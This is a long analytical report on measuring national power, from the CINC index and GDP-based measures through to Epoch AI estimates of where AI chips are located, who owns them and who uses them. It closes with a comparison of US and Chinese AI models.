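China scores almost twice as high as the United States, mostly because it makes more than half of the world's steel. Steel adds 9 percentage points to China's score, while the entire American score is less than 13. Without the steel term, China leads by only 17 percent to 14, and without the two population terms as well, the United States leads by 21 percent to 16.

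Steel was a sensible choice for an index that starts in 1816, since for much of the period since then it went into railways, guns and battleships. It is a much weaker measure of a modern armed force, which also depends on electronics and software. The index also in effect counts population twice, because a country with many people usually has many people in cities. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls the selection and weighting of variables in such indices essentially arbitrary. If military spending counted for 41 percent of the total instead of 17, with the rest split evenly among the other variables, the two countries would tie.

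Data errors can affect an index as much as its weights do. An early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. Correcting the entry lowered Russia's CINC score from 0.11 to 0.05. The project also warns that each of the six indicators has quirks that limit comparison over time.

### Predicting the outcomes of disputes

To test how well CINC predicts who wins disputes, researchers usually turn it into a capability ratio, which is one side's score divided by the sum of both scores. If state A has a score of 0.20 and state B has 0.05, A's ratio is 0.80. If CINC is a good measure of power, states with high ratios should win more often than states with low ones.

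National power indices barely predict who wins. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, which is computed from CINC scores, was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data to predict the outcomes of past disputes. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score was about ten times better than the ratio, so much of the problem is how CINC combines the data. CINC is a plain average, which counts one percentage point of steel the same as one point of military spending, in both 1850 and 2000 and against every opponent, while a trained model can let those weights vary.

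A tenfold improvement on a very weak predictor can still be modest, however. If the capability ratio removed 1 percent of the error in a forecast, a measure ten times better would remove 10 percent. Material resources may not be enough to predict who will win a particular dispute.

Most militarized disputes end in stalemate, which makes any index look worse than it may be. Suppose 70 out of 100 do. Always predicting a stalemate would be right 70 times, while always predicting that the stronger side wins would be right at most 30 times, however good the measure of strength. Success rates from tests that leave out stalemates therefore can't be compared with rates from tests that include them.

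States also choose which disputes to have. Suppose that in 80 of 100 confrontations, one side is much stronger and would win 95 percent of the time. In the other 20, the sides are so close that an index picks the winner only half the time. If all 100 became disputes, the index would be right in 86. But if the weaker side backs down in 70 of the lopsided cases before anyone threatens force, only 30 disputes enter the data, and the index is right in about 65 percent of them. The data leave out the 70 cases in which the stronger state got what it wanted without threatening force. So resources can give a state a great deal of power even if they correlate only weakly with dispute outcomes.

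Carroll and Kenkel also checked whether a better measure of power changes findings about war. They repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues on how the balance of power and the existing division of benefits between two states affect the chance of conflict. With DOE scores, and contrary to the original conclusions, conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had most of the power. In replications of 18 other studies of pairs of states, replacing the standard measure with DOE scores usually improved the fit, both on the data used to estimate the model and on data held back from it. The held-back data are the more demanding test, because a flexible model can fit random noise in the data used to estimate it.

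The DOE score has a serious drawback for measuring the largest share, though, because it is a forecast about two particular states, and forecasts about pairs do not add up to a world total. A might be likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, perhaps because of where they are or what each can use against the others. No single ranking would fit those three forecasts, and neither would a percentage for each state. The DOE score predicts better than CINC and comes closer to measuring power over others, but it does not give each state a share of the world total, which is the one convenience that made CINC attractive.

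Kitchen objects to any test of power by victories. He argues that power is a capacity, and that treating it as identical to its successful use is a fallacy. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to achieve its aims there. This is a good reason not to judge an index by one war, but it is a weaker objection to tests on hundreds of disputes, because a state with more capacity to prevail ought to prevail more often, once the analyst has accounted for the cases that never became disputes.

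### Gross and net resources

CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) are both gross measures, meaning they count what a country has or makes without deducting what it must spend to maintain itself. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that this is their main flaw. A large, poor population produces a lot in total but consumes most of it, and the government has to police, protect and serve everyone. Beckley proposes measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, which makes China look weaker than its gross totals do.

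Nobody has complete accounts of this kind for the past two hundred years, so Beckley uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If two countries have equal GDP and one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score. He tested the idea on wars and disputes involving great powers over that period, and reports that net measures predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross ones. He also put his measure into recently published studies and found that it improved the fit in most of them. That improvement was measured on the same data used to fit the models, so it is weaker evidence than Carroll and Kenkel's tests on held-back data.

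Beckley had earlier studied why some armies fight better than others. According to Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that democracy and Western culture no longer explained differences in military power once he held GDP per person constant, and that democracy even seemed to weaken countries. He argued that economic development brings technology, infrastructure and skilled people, and that military spending achieves little without them. He regarded the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception. The finding supports giving income per person some weight, but it doesn't show that simple multiplication produces the right weight.

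Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita produces some strange results. At 2025 prices and market exchange rates, the United States scores about ten times as high as China, and China scores about the same as Germany. It's hard to think of a contest, except over wealth, in which Germany and China are equals. The formula is also the same as GDP squared divided by population, so it squares any errors in GDP. Kitchen mentions that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent in 2014 when statisticians revised how they calculated it. That revision would have raised Nigeria's score by 257 percent, even though the country itself hadn't changed.

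The product can fall when states join together, which matters for measuring the share of an alliance or an empire. Take a rich state of 10 million people with an output of 100, and a poor one of 90 million with an output of 90. Their outputs per million people are 10 and 1, so they score 1,000 and 90. If they merge, the new state has an output of 190, or 1.9 per million people, and scores 361. By this measure, the rich state loses almost two thirds of its power when it acquires the poor one. A state can lose power this way if the new province costs more to hold than it yields. But the formula gives this result whenever two states with such different incomes unite, even if they unite willingly and the rich one keeps its whole army.

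### Output after subsistence, and stocks of weapons

Surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, is a more literal way of deducting costs. *The Balance of Power and War* defines it as GDP minus the minimum spending needed to keep the population at subsistence. The idea is that a state can spend only what remains on weapons or comforts.

Nineteenth-century Britain and China show the effect of the deduction. The table uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 international dollars, and assumes that subsistence costs $400 a year. Britain here means the United Kingdom without its empire.

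| | China 1820 | Britain 1820 | China 1870 | Britain 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 381 | 21 | 358 | 31 |
| GDP ($ billions) | 229 | 36 | 190 | 100 |
| GDP per person ($) | 600 | 1,706 | 530 | 3,190 |
| Surplus over $400 a head ($ billions) | 76 | 28 | 47 | 88 |
| GDP × GDP per person, relative to Britain in 1820 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

In 1870 China still had nearly twice Britain's GDP, but Britain had nearly twice China's surplus. The net measures therefore show Britain's advantage decades before GDP does. In 1820, however, China leads on all the net measures, so they would not have clearly predicted Britain's victory in the Opium War of 1839. Britain's revenue, credit and ships mattered more in that war.

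Surplus is also practical for computing shares, because when states merge, the surplus of the union is the sum of its members' surpluses. Its weakness is that deducting subsistence now makes little difference for the largest countries. At $3 a day, subsistence takes only about 4 percent of China's present GDP at local prices, so China's surplus is nearly the same as its GDP. Beckley wanted to deduct the costs of policing, pensions and health care, which are far larger for a modern state than the cost of bare survival.

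Economic measures describe what a state could turn into force, given time. Mark Souva's 2023 measure of material military power is instead based on the military equipment a state already has, year by year from 1865 to 2019. As a measure, equipment has an advantage over military spending, which Kitchen criticises as an input. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise spending without adding capability, and a single year's budget leaves out the ships and aircraft bought in earlier years. But a count of equipment measures only the force at hand. In 1939 the United States had an army of fewer than 200,000 men and the world's largest economy. A count of its weapons would have indicated fairly well what it could do that year, but not what it could do by 1944.

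Even a perfect inventory of resources leaves out how their owner uses them. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study of the Russo-Japanese War, the war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, attributes much of the outcome to power projection, doctrine, geopolitical constraints and readiness. It concludes that theories built on CINC and GDP struggle to predict specific conflicts even when they describe long-run competition well. Commitment also matters. Kitchen notes that a stronger but less interested state may win at first and then get distracted, while the weaker one keeps coming back to the issue. He recommends war games and similar simulations, which let analysts observe how people use an advantage and how opponents respond. These give insight into a specified contest, but they don't produce a number that can be compared across two centuries.

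### The largest state's share over two centuries

CINC and GDP are both flawed measures of national power, but by either one, no state has come close to holding most of the world's power in the last two hundred years.

| Measure | Early 19th century | Mid-20th century | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | Britain, 34% (1816) | United States, 38% (1945) | China, about 24% (2022) |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | China, 33% (1820) | United States, 27% (1950) | China, about 20% (2025) |
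| GDP at market exchange rates | | | United States, about 26% (2025) |

The British figure for 1816 is too high as a share of the world. The Correlates of War project did not count China as a member of the state system until 1860, so the 1816 total leaves out a third of humanity. The American figure for 1945 is more reliable, but it comes from an unusual year, when the other industrial powers were in ruins.

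The last two rows differ because they treat prices differently. Market exchange rates value a country's output at what it would sell for in dollars. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in local prices, since haircuts, meals and soldiers cost less in China than in the United States. PPP is better for measuring what a state can buy at home, such as soldiers and locally made weapons, and market rates are better for what it has to buy abroad. The United States has about 26 percent of world GDP at market rates and 15 percent at PPP, while China has about 17 percent at market rates and 20 percent at PPP.

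Sea power has been far more concentrated. In *Seapower in Global Politics* (1988), George Modelski and William Thompson counted the warships and naval spending of the leading maritime states since 1494. They classed a state as a world power if it had at least 50 percent of the naval capability of all the powers with ocean-going fleets. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States each passed that mark, Britain in two separate periods. A fleet with more than half of the total outweighs all the others combined, which gives this threshold a rationale that a quarter of GDP lacks. The oceans are also connected, so a fleet can gather where it is needed, which an army spread over several continents can't do.

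The naval total covers only the main naval powers, so it overstates the leader's share of all navies. The threshold also marks dominance only at sea, and Britain's majority there did not give it control of the European continent, let alone the world. Today, even which navy leads depends on the unit of measurement, since China's navy has more warships than the American navy but far less tonnage, and three aircraft carriers to America's eleven.

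### Whether the world is still unipolar

Scholars call the world unipolar when one state is far more powerful than any other. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, most agreed that the world was unipolar, with the United States as the leading state. They now disagree about whether it still is, partly because they disagree about how to measure power. The table gives American power as a multiple of China's on several measures.

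| Measure | United States relative to China |
|---|---|
| CINC, 2022 | 0.5 |
| GDP at PPP, 2025 | 0.75 |
| Surplus over $3 a day at PPP, 2025 | 0.8 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | 1.6 |
| GDP × GDP per person at PPP, 2025 | 2.3 |
| Military spending, 2022 | 3.0 |
| GDP × GDP per person at market rates, 2025 | 10 |

The United States has half of China's power or ten times as much, depending on the row, so no single index is enough to determine polarity.

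Beckley's book *Unrivaled* (2018) argues, against a common expectation at the time, that the United States will remain the only superpower. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* recalls that the International Monetary Fund announced in 2014 that China's GDP had passed America's at purchasing power parity, and that many analysts expected it to do the same at market exchange rates within a few years. Instead, China's GDP at market rates reached about three quarters of America's in 2021 and has since fallen to below two thirds. Beckley's scepticism about Chinese totals has held up well on this point, although a weak currency and falling Chinese prices explain part of the change.

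Lind (2024), by contrast, argues that China's rise has made the world bipolar again. She decides whether China counts as a pole by comparing it with earlier great powers, which is a reasonable standard. By most estimates the Soviet economy never reached half the size of the American one, yet hardly anyone doubts that the Cold War was bipolar. China's economy today is well over half the size of America's on either measure of GDP. Anyone who calls the present world unipolar because of America's economic lead would have to call the world of 1970 unipolar too.

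Much of the disagreement is therefore about a label. Both sides can accept that the United States leads in wealth, military spending and reach across the oceans, and that China leads in industrial volume and has become a formidable opponent near its own coast. Kitchen advises describing power domain by domain instead of choosing a label. The labels are also a poor guide to how close any state is to controlling the rest, because unipolarity requires only a large gap between the first state and the second. The first can still have less than all the others combined, and on most of these measures the United States has far less.

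### No term for AI

None of these indices includes AI, so it affects them only indirectly. CINC is built from six components, the DOE score draws on the same data, and GDP and surplus count all output alike. Data centres raise energy consumption, which CINC assigns to the country where they stand, even if a foreign company owns the chips. Sales of AI services raise GDP. If AI systems increased a country's output by half without adding any people, its GDP would rise by 50 percent and its score on Beckley's product by 125 percent, but its CINC score might hardly change.

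Someone could add AI computing capacity to CINC as a seventh component with equal weight, though that weight would again be a guess. On the 2022 figures, China's six shares add up to 65 percentage points more than America's, so the American share of computing capacity would have to exceed the Chinese share by 65 points for the two countries to score the same. That margin would be the same whether AI turned out to be decisive in war or nearly useless.

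The dispute data end in 2014, before any state had AI systems of the present kind, so models trained on them can't be used to estimate how much such systems help a state win. It also isn't clear that a state's share is the right input to the formula. Kitchen asks, for every domain, whether advantage comes from rank, the size of the gap or distance to the frontier. A country with half as much steel as another can usually build about half as many ships, but a country with half the leader's computing capacity might have AI models that are almost as good, or models that lose every time.

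## Chip inventories: where AI computing power is, who owns it and who uses it

Computing capacity, or compute, is the easiest AI resource to count. It consists of physical chips, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them. Most of those companies report their sales to investors, and customs officers record many of the shipments. The data centres that hold the chips also draw so much electricity that outsiders can estimate their size. Other AI resources are harder to count because developers keep their data and training methods secret, and researchers' skill has no unit of measurement.

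The most detailed public count of AI chips is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects statistics on AI. Together with Epoch AI's related databases, it helps show where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them. The country with the most AI compute has about 72 percent of the world's total, the company that owns the most has about 25 percent, and the company that uses the most has about 11 percent.

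### What an H100-equivalent measures

AI chips vary greatly in speed, so counting them one by one would be misleading. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, using as its yardstick the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip / peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the maximum number of 8-bit operations per second listed in the chip's specifications. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in 8 bits each, a compact format that developers now widely use to train and run AI models. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

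H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated speed, but chips do less useful work than that speed implies because they sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 in Epoch AI's sales table, but its memory is slightly faster than the H100's. China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At 0.15 each, that is roughly 1.5 million chips. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and for such work those chips could match more than a million H100s.

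Other errors run in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported an index that compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their speed. It found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models on long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate how good the newest chips are at this work, and an actor with mostly older chips has a smaller share of useful capacity than its share of rated compute.

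### How Epoch AI builds its estimates

Nvidia sells more AI compute than anyone else and reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting this revenue among chip types, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an average price. It puts revenue from the H100 and the similar H200 at about $126 billion through October 2025. That would be 4.2 million chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, but 5 million at $25,000.

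Epoch AI's model matches well with totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. Huang said that, outside China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 7 percent lower than Huang's. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI had raised some of its price assumptions in light of his statement.

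There is less evidence for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of volume. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

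The world total also depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the first edition of the sales data in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running at that date because installation takes time: about 16 million if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

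### Where the chips are

To locate AI chips, Epoch AI uses customs records and adds the chips that countries make for themselves. By its count, dated October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China and about 18 percent in all other countries combined. The American share is well above the 50 percent threshold that Modelski and Thompson used to identify a dominant naval power.

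Customs records are less reliable when traders have a reason to hide a shipment. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But trading partners' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling.

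The country where AI chips are located can tax them, regulate them, cut off their power or, in an emergency, seize them. But it doesn't necessarily decide how they are used. For example, American companies run data centres abroad, and foreign companies can rent chips in America.

### A country ranking that counted unbuilt data centres

Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. A widely copied ranking that uses Epoch AI's data, TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, lists about 79 million in the top ten countries alone. It puts the United States first with 39.7 million, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million and China seventh with 400,000.

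The ranking's own figures can't all be right. It gives the Emirates 188,000 AI chips, each of which would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s to reach the total computing power it lists. The fastest Nvidia chips in the underlying data are only about as powerful as 2.5 H100s. The ten countries would also need 35 gigawatts of power, while all the chips in the January count needed little more than 10.

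TRG's source was not the sales database but Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. This list includes sites that companies or governments have only announced. Adding up just the planned sites reproduces the ranking almost exactly for five countries:

| Country | TRG's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Planned sites in the cluster list (millions) | Largest planned site |
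|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | about 23 | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.2 | second phase of a site at Neom, planned for 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3-gigawatt site, planned for 2028 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1-gigawatt campus, planned for 2028 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | Reliance site in Gujarat, planned for 2027 |

Planned sites therefore explain the error. They also make up most of the American total, about half of which comes from one rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI marked "Unlikely". Some plans are counted twice. The Emirati total includes both the 5-gigawatt campus and the Stargate site within it.

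The mistake also changes how the countries rank. In TRG's figures, the United Arab Emirates has 29 percent of the top ten countries' compute and China has 0.5 percent. Countries that announce huge projects move up the ranking, and China moves down because outsiders know little about its plans. Federal Reserve staff (2026) handled the same kind of data more carefully. They charted planned clusters separately from existing ones, left China out of the chart of plans, and treated their figures for China's existing clusters as a lower bound.

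### Who owns the chips

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American ones (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google led with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

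To get these figures, Epoch AI divides the chips in its sales database among buyers, using company filings, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It defines ownership informally because it aims to show who controls the compute, so the definition is less suited to questions about finance. Epoch AI counts a cloud company's chips as the company's own even when an AI developer rents all of them, and it may attribute a data centre to a technology company that owns it jointly with investors.

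These figures conflict with a claim, reported by Stead and Hobbs, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds of global AI compute. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5 percent of the total, which leaves just under 60 percent for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle combined. The claim may originally have been about all five companies, or it may refer to a later date or a different measure of control.

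A rough concentration index is possible even without a separate figure for every company. Google has 25 percent and Meta 11.5, so Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share the remaining 34.5. If those three are equal, the squares of the five shares add up to 0.115:

0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.0625 + 0.0529 = 0.115

If one of the three is as large as Google and another has the rest, the sum is 0.147. The other owners add little because most are much smaller. SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has about 3 percent. Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave have most of what remains. The index is therefore between about 0.12 and 0.15, equivalent to seven to nine owners of equal size.

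Governments own very little of the world's AI compute directly. Projects that governments outside the United States support or arrange made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of the chips. A state that wants to use this compute usually has to buy access, pass a law or pressure an owner.

### Why China's share appears as 15, 10 or 5 percent

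Three figures for China's share are in circulation, and all of them come from Epoch AI's data.

| China's share | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | performance of known AI clusters in China | May 2025 |
| about 10% | compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including chips made there | October 2026 |
| just over 5% | compute that Chinese companies bought through official channels | end of 2025 |

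The highest figure is the least reliable estimate of China's share of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the cluster list, covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, so its shares depend on which clusters the researchers could find. If the fraction they found of China's capacity was 1.6 times as large as the fraction they found elsewhere, a true Chinese share of 10 percent would appear as 15 percent. Part of the difference between the estimates may also be real, because China's share has been falling as American companies add compute faster than Chinese ones.

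Smuggling could explain most of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. The April 2026 estimate by Epoch AI is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies had roughly 1.1 million from legal imports and domestic production. Adding the smuggled chips has a large effect on China's share of the 20 million sold:

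| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1 million | 5 to 6% |
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 13 to 14% |

The world total stays the same in every row, because Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips to someone else.

Epoch AI blended two estimates to reach its median. The first adds up public allegations of chips being diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false or exaggerated cases and for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Reporters' evidence suggests there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of 700,000. The blended median of 660,000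 is close to the higher of the two because both distributions have long upper tails.

Nearly nine tenths of the 282,000 in the diversion estimate comes from two cases, the allegations about employees of the server maker Supermicro and those about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Most of these allegations have not yet reached a verdict. The estimate depends just as much on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 percent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the range it assumed is wide enough to change the result severalfold.

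Other estimates are similar but provide only limited confirmation. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used part of the same method for its grey-market estimate, so an error in the original assumptions would affect all three.

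The three shares in the first table exclude compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Chinese companies could therefore use a larger share of compute than they own or than is located in China. China's share would still be far below America's. Even with smuggling at the top of the range, Chinese companies would own less than a fifth as much compute as the five American hyperscalers.

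China's own chipmakers are not closing the gap. Quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's sales table put Huawei's output at about 6.5 percent of Nvidia's in the first three quarters of 2024. Epoch AI expects this ratio to be less than 4 percent in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The 2028 forecast depends on export controls, which governments can loosen. Huawei's output could also grow while the ratio falls. If Nvidia's output grows tenfold and Huawei's grows threefold, the ratio falls by 70 percent.

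Individual sites show a similar gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country could make up for smaller sites by building many of them, but only if it had enough chips to fill them.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most advanced AI models, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories have to share them with cloud customers, advertising systems and other services.

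Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers (companies whose models perform at or near the current best) had for research, training and running their models in December 2025. The last column shows each median estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running at the time.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
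|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's share would be 9 percent of all chips sold by then, or 15 percent if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. The five developers together had about 38 percent under the middle assumption. The rest went to smaller AI developers, open models that anyone can run, and other uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

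The OpenAI estimate starts from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing 1.9 gigawatts by 1.74 million H100-equivalents gives about 1,100 watts each, compared with about 1,900 watts at the end of 2023. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, which is why OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year while its power only tripled. An estimate based on the company's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar number of chips.

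The estimate for Anthropic rests partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put the company at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, but the total can't be very far off, because Anthropic used about 500,000 H100-equivalents at one Amazon campus in Indiana and rented many more elsewhere. The estimate for SpaceXAI has a narrow interval because most of the company's compute was in two well-studied data centres. The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because nobody outside Google knows how much of Google's computing power goes to DeepMind, so DeepMind rather than OpenAI may have been the largest user.

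It isn't always clear which company is using a chip. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI gets some of the revenue but doesn't operate the machines. According to Epoch AI, counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most.

### Concentration by country, owner and user

The available data don't break down the whole world total, so the index has a range for each question.

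| Question | Largest holder | Largest share | Concentration index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | United States | 72% | 0.53 to 0.56 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Who owns them? | Google | 25% | 0.12 to 0.15 | 7 to 9 |
| Who uses them? | OpenAI | 11% | 0.03 to 0.10 | 10 to 31 |

For location, the low end of the index is its value if many countries share the remaining 18 percent, and the high end is its value if one country has all of it. For use, the low end is the value if every user outside the five developers is small, and the high end is the value if each of them is as large as OpenAI. The numbers are rough, but the ranges for the three questions don't overlap, so the order is clear. Compute is highly concentrated by country, moderately by owner and much less by user.

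The firm that uses AI chips may not own them. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee to Anthropic. The data centre held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half as much compute as SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the computing power in use, but the chips kept the same owner and stayed in the same country. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips while the contract lasts, SpaceX decides whether to renew it, and the American government can set rules for both.

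Shares of use can also change quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. World compute tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of that year had been added during it. If sales grew 2.5-fold again, buyers would add some 33 million in 2026, and more than half of the world's stock at the end of 2026 would be chips that the 2025 shares don't count. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the computing power of all chips sold up to the end of 2025.

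OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. But as their share rises, there is less capacity left to take from others, and eventually they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold yearly growth from there would require this spending to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

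## Market and performance data: models, revenue and supply bottlenecks

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only months ahead. Compute is an input, and countries and firms differ in how much they get out of it. Data on model performance, revenue and supply chains give some idea of the results, but each kind ranks the leading firms differently.

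### Why benchmark scores do not add up to shares

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Scores can't be used as shares of world capability, because one model's correct answers don't leave fewer for the others. Two models that each solve 80 percent of a test have mostly solved the same problems.

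Dividing each score by the sum of all scores doesn't help, because the result depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Models A and B both answer all the easy ones, but A answers 40 of the hard ones and B answers 10. They score 90 and 60, so A has 60 percent of the combined score. If the test's makers drop the easy questions, the scores become 40 and 10, and A's share rises to 80 percent though neither model has changed.

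Ratings from head-to-head contests have a similar problem. On the website Arena, people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the site turns their choices into a rating for each model. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the leading American model of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a rating of 1,503 and the leading Chinese one 1,464, a gap of 2.7 percent. But the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the result of any contest. What matters is the difference of 39 points, which by the standard formula for such ratings means that people prefer the American model's answer 56 percent of the time:

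Chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Even this figure covers only the questions people happen to ask. If most of them are easy, the two models will often answer equally well, and the contests will not show how much they differ on hard tasks.

### How many months behind

Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in time avoids the problem of arbitrary scales. Researchers find the date when an American model first reached the score of China's best current model, then count the months since. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this date as long as the models stay in the same order.

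By this measure, China's best models were about six and a half months behind in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The lag has lasted longer than some experts expected. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that China would probably match American models that year. That was reasonable at the time, since a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come within 5 Arena points of the leader that February. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

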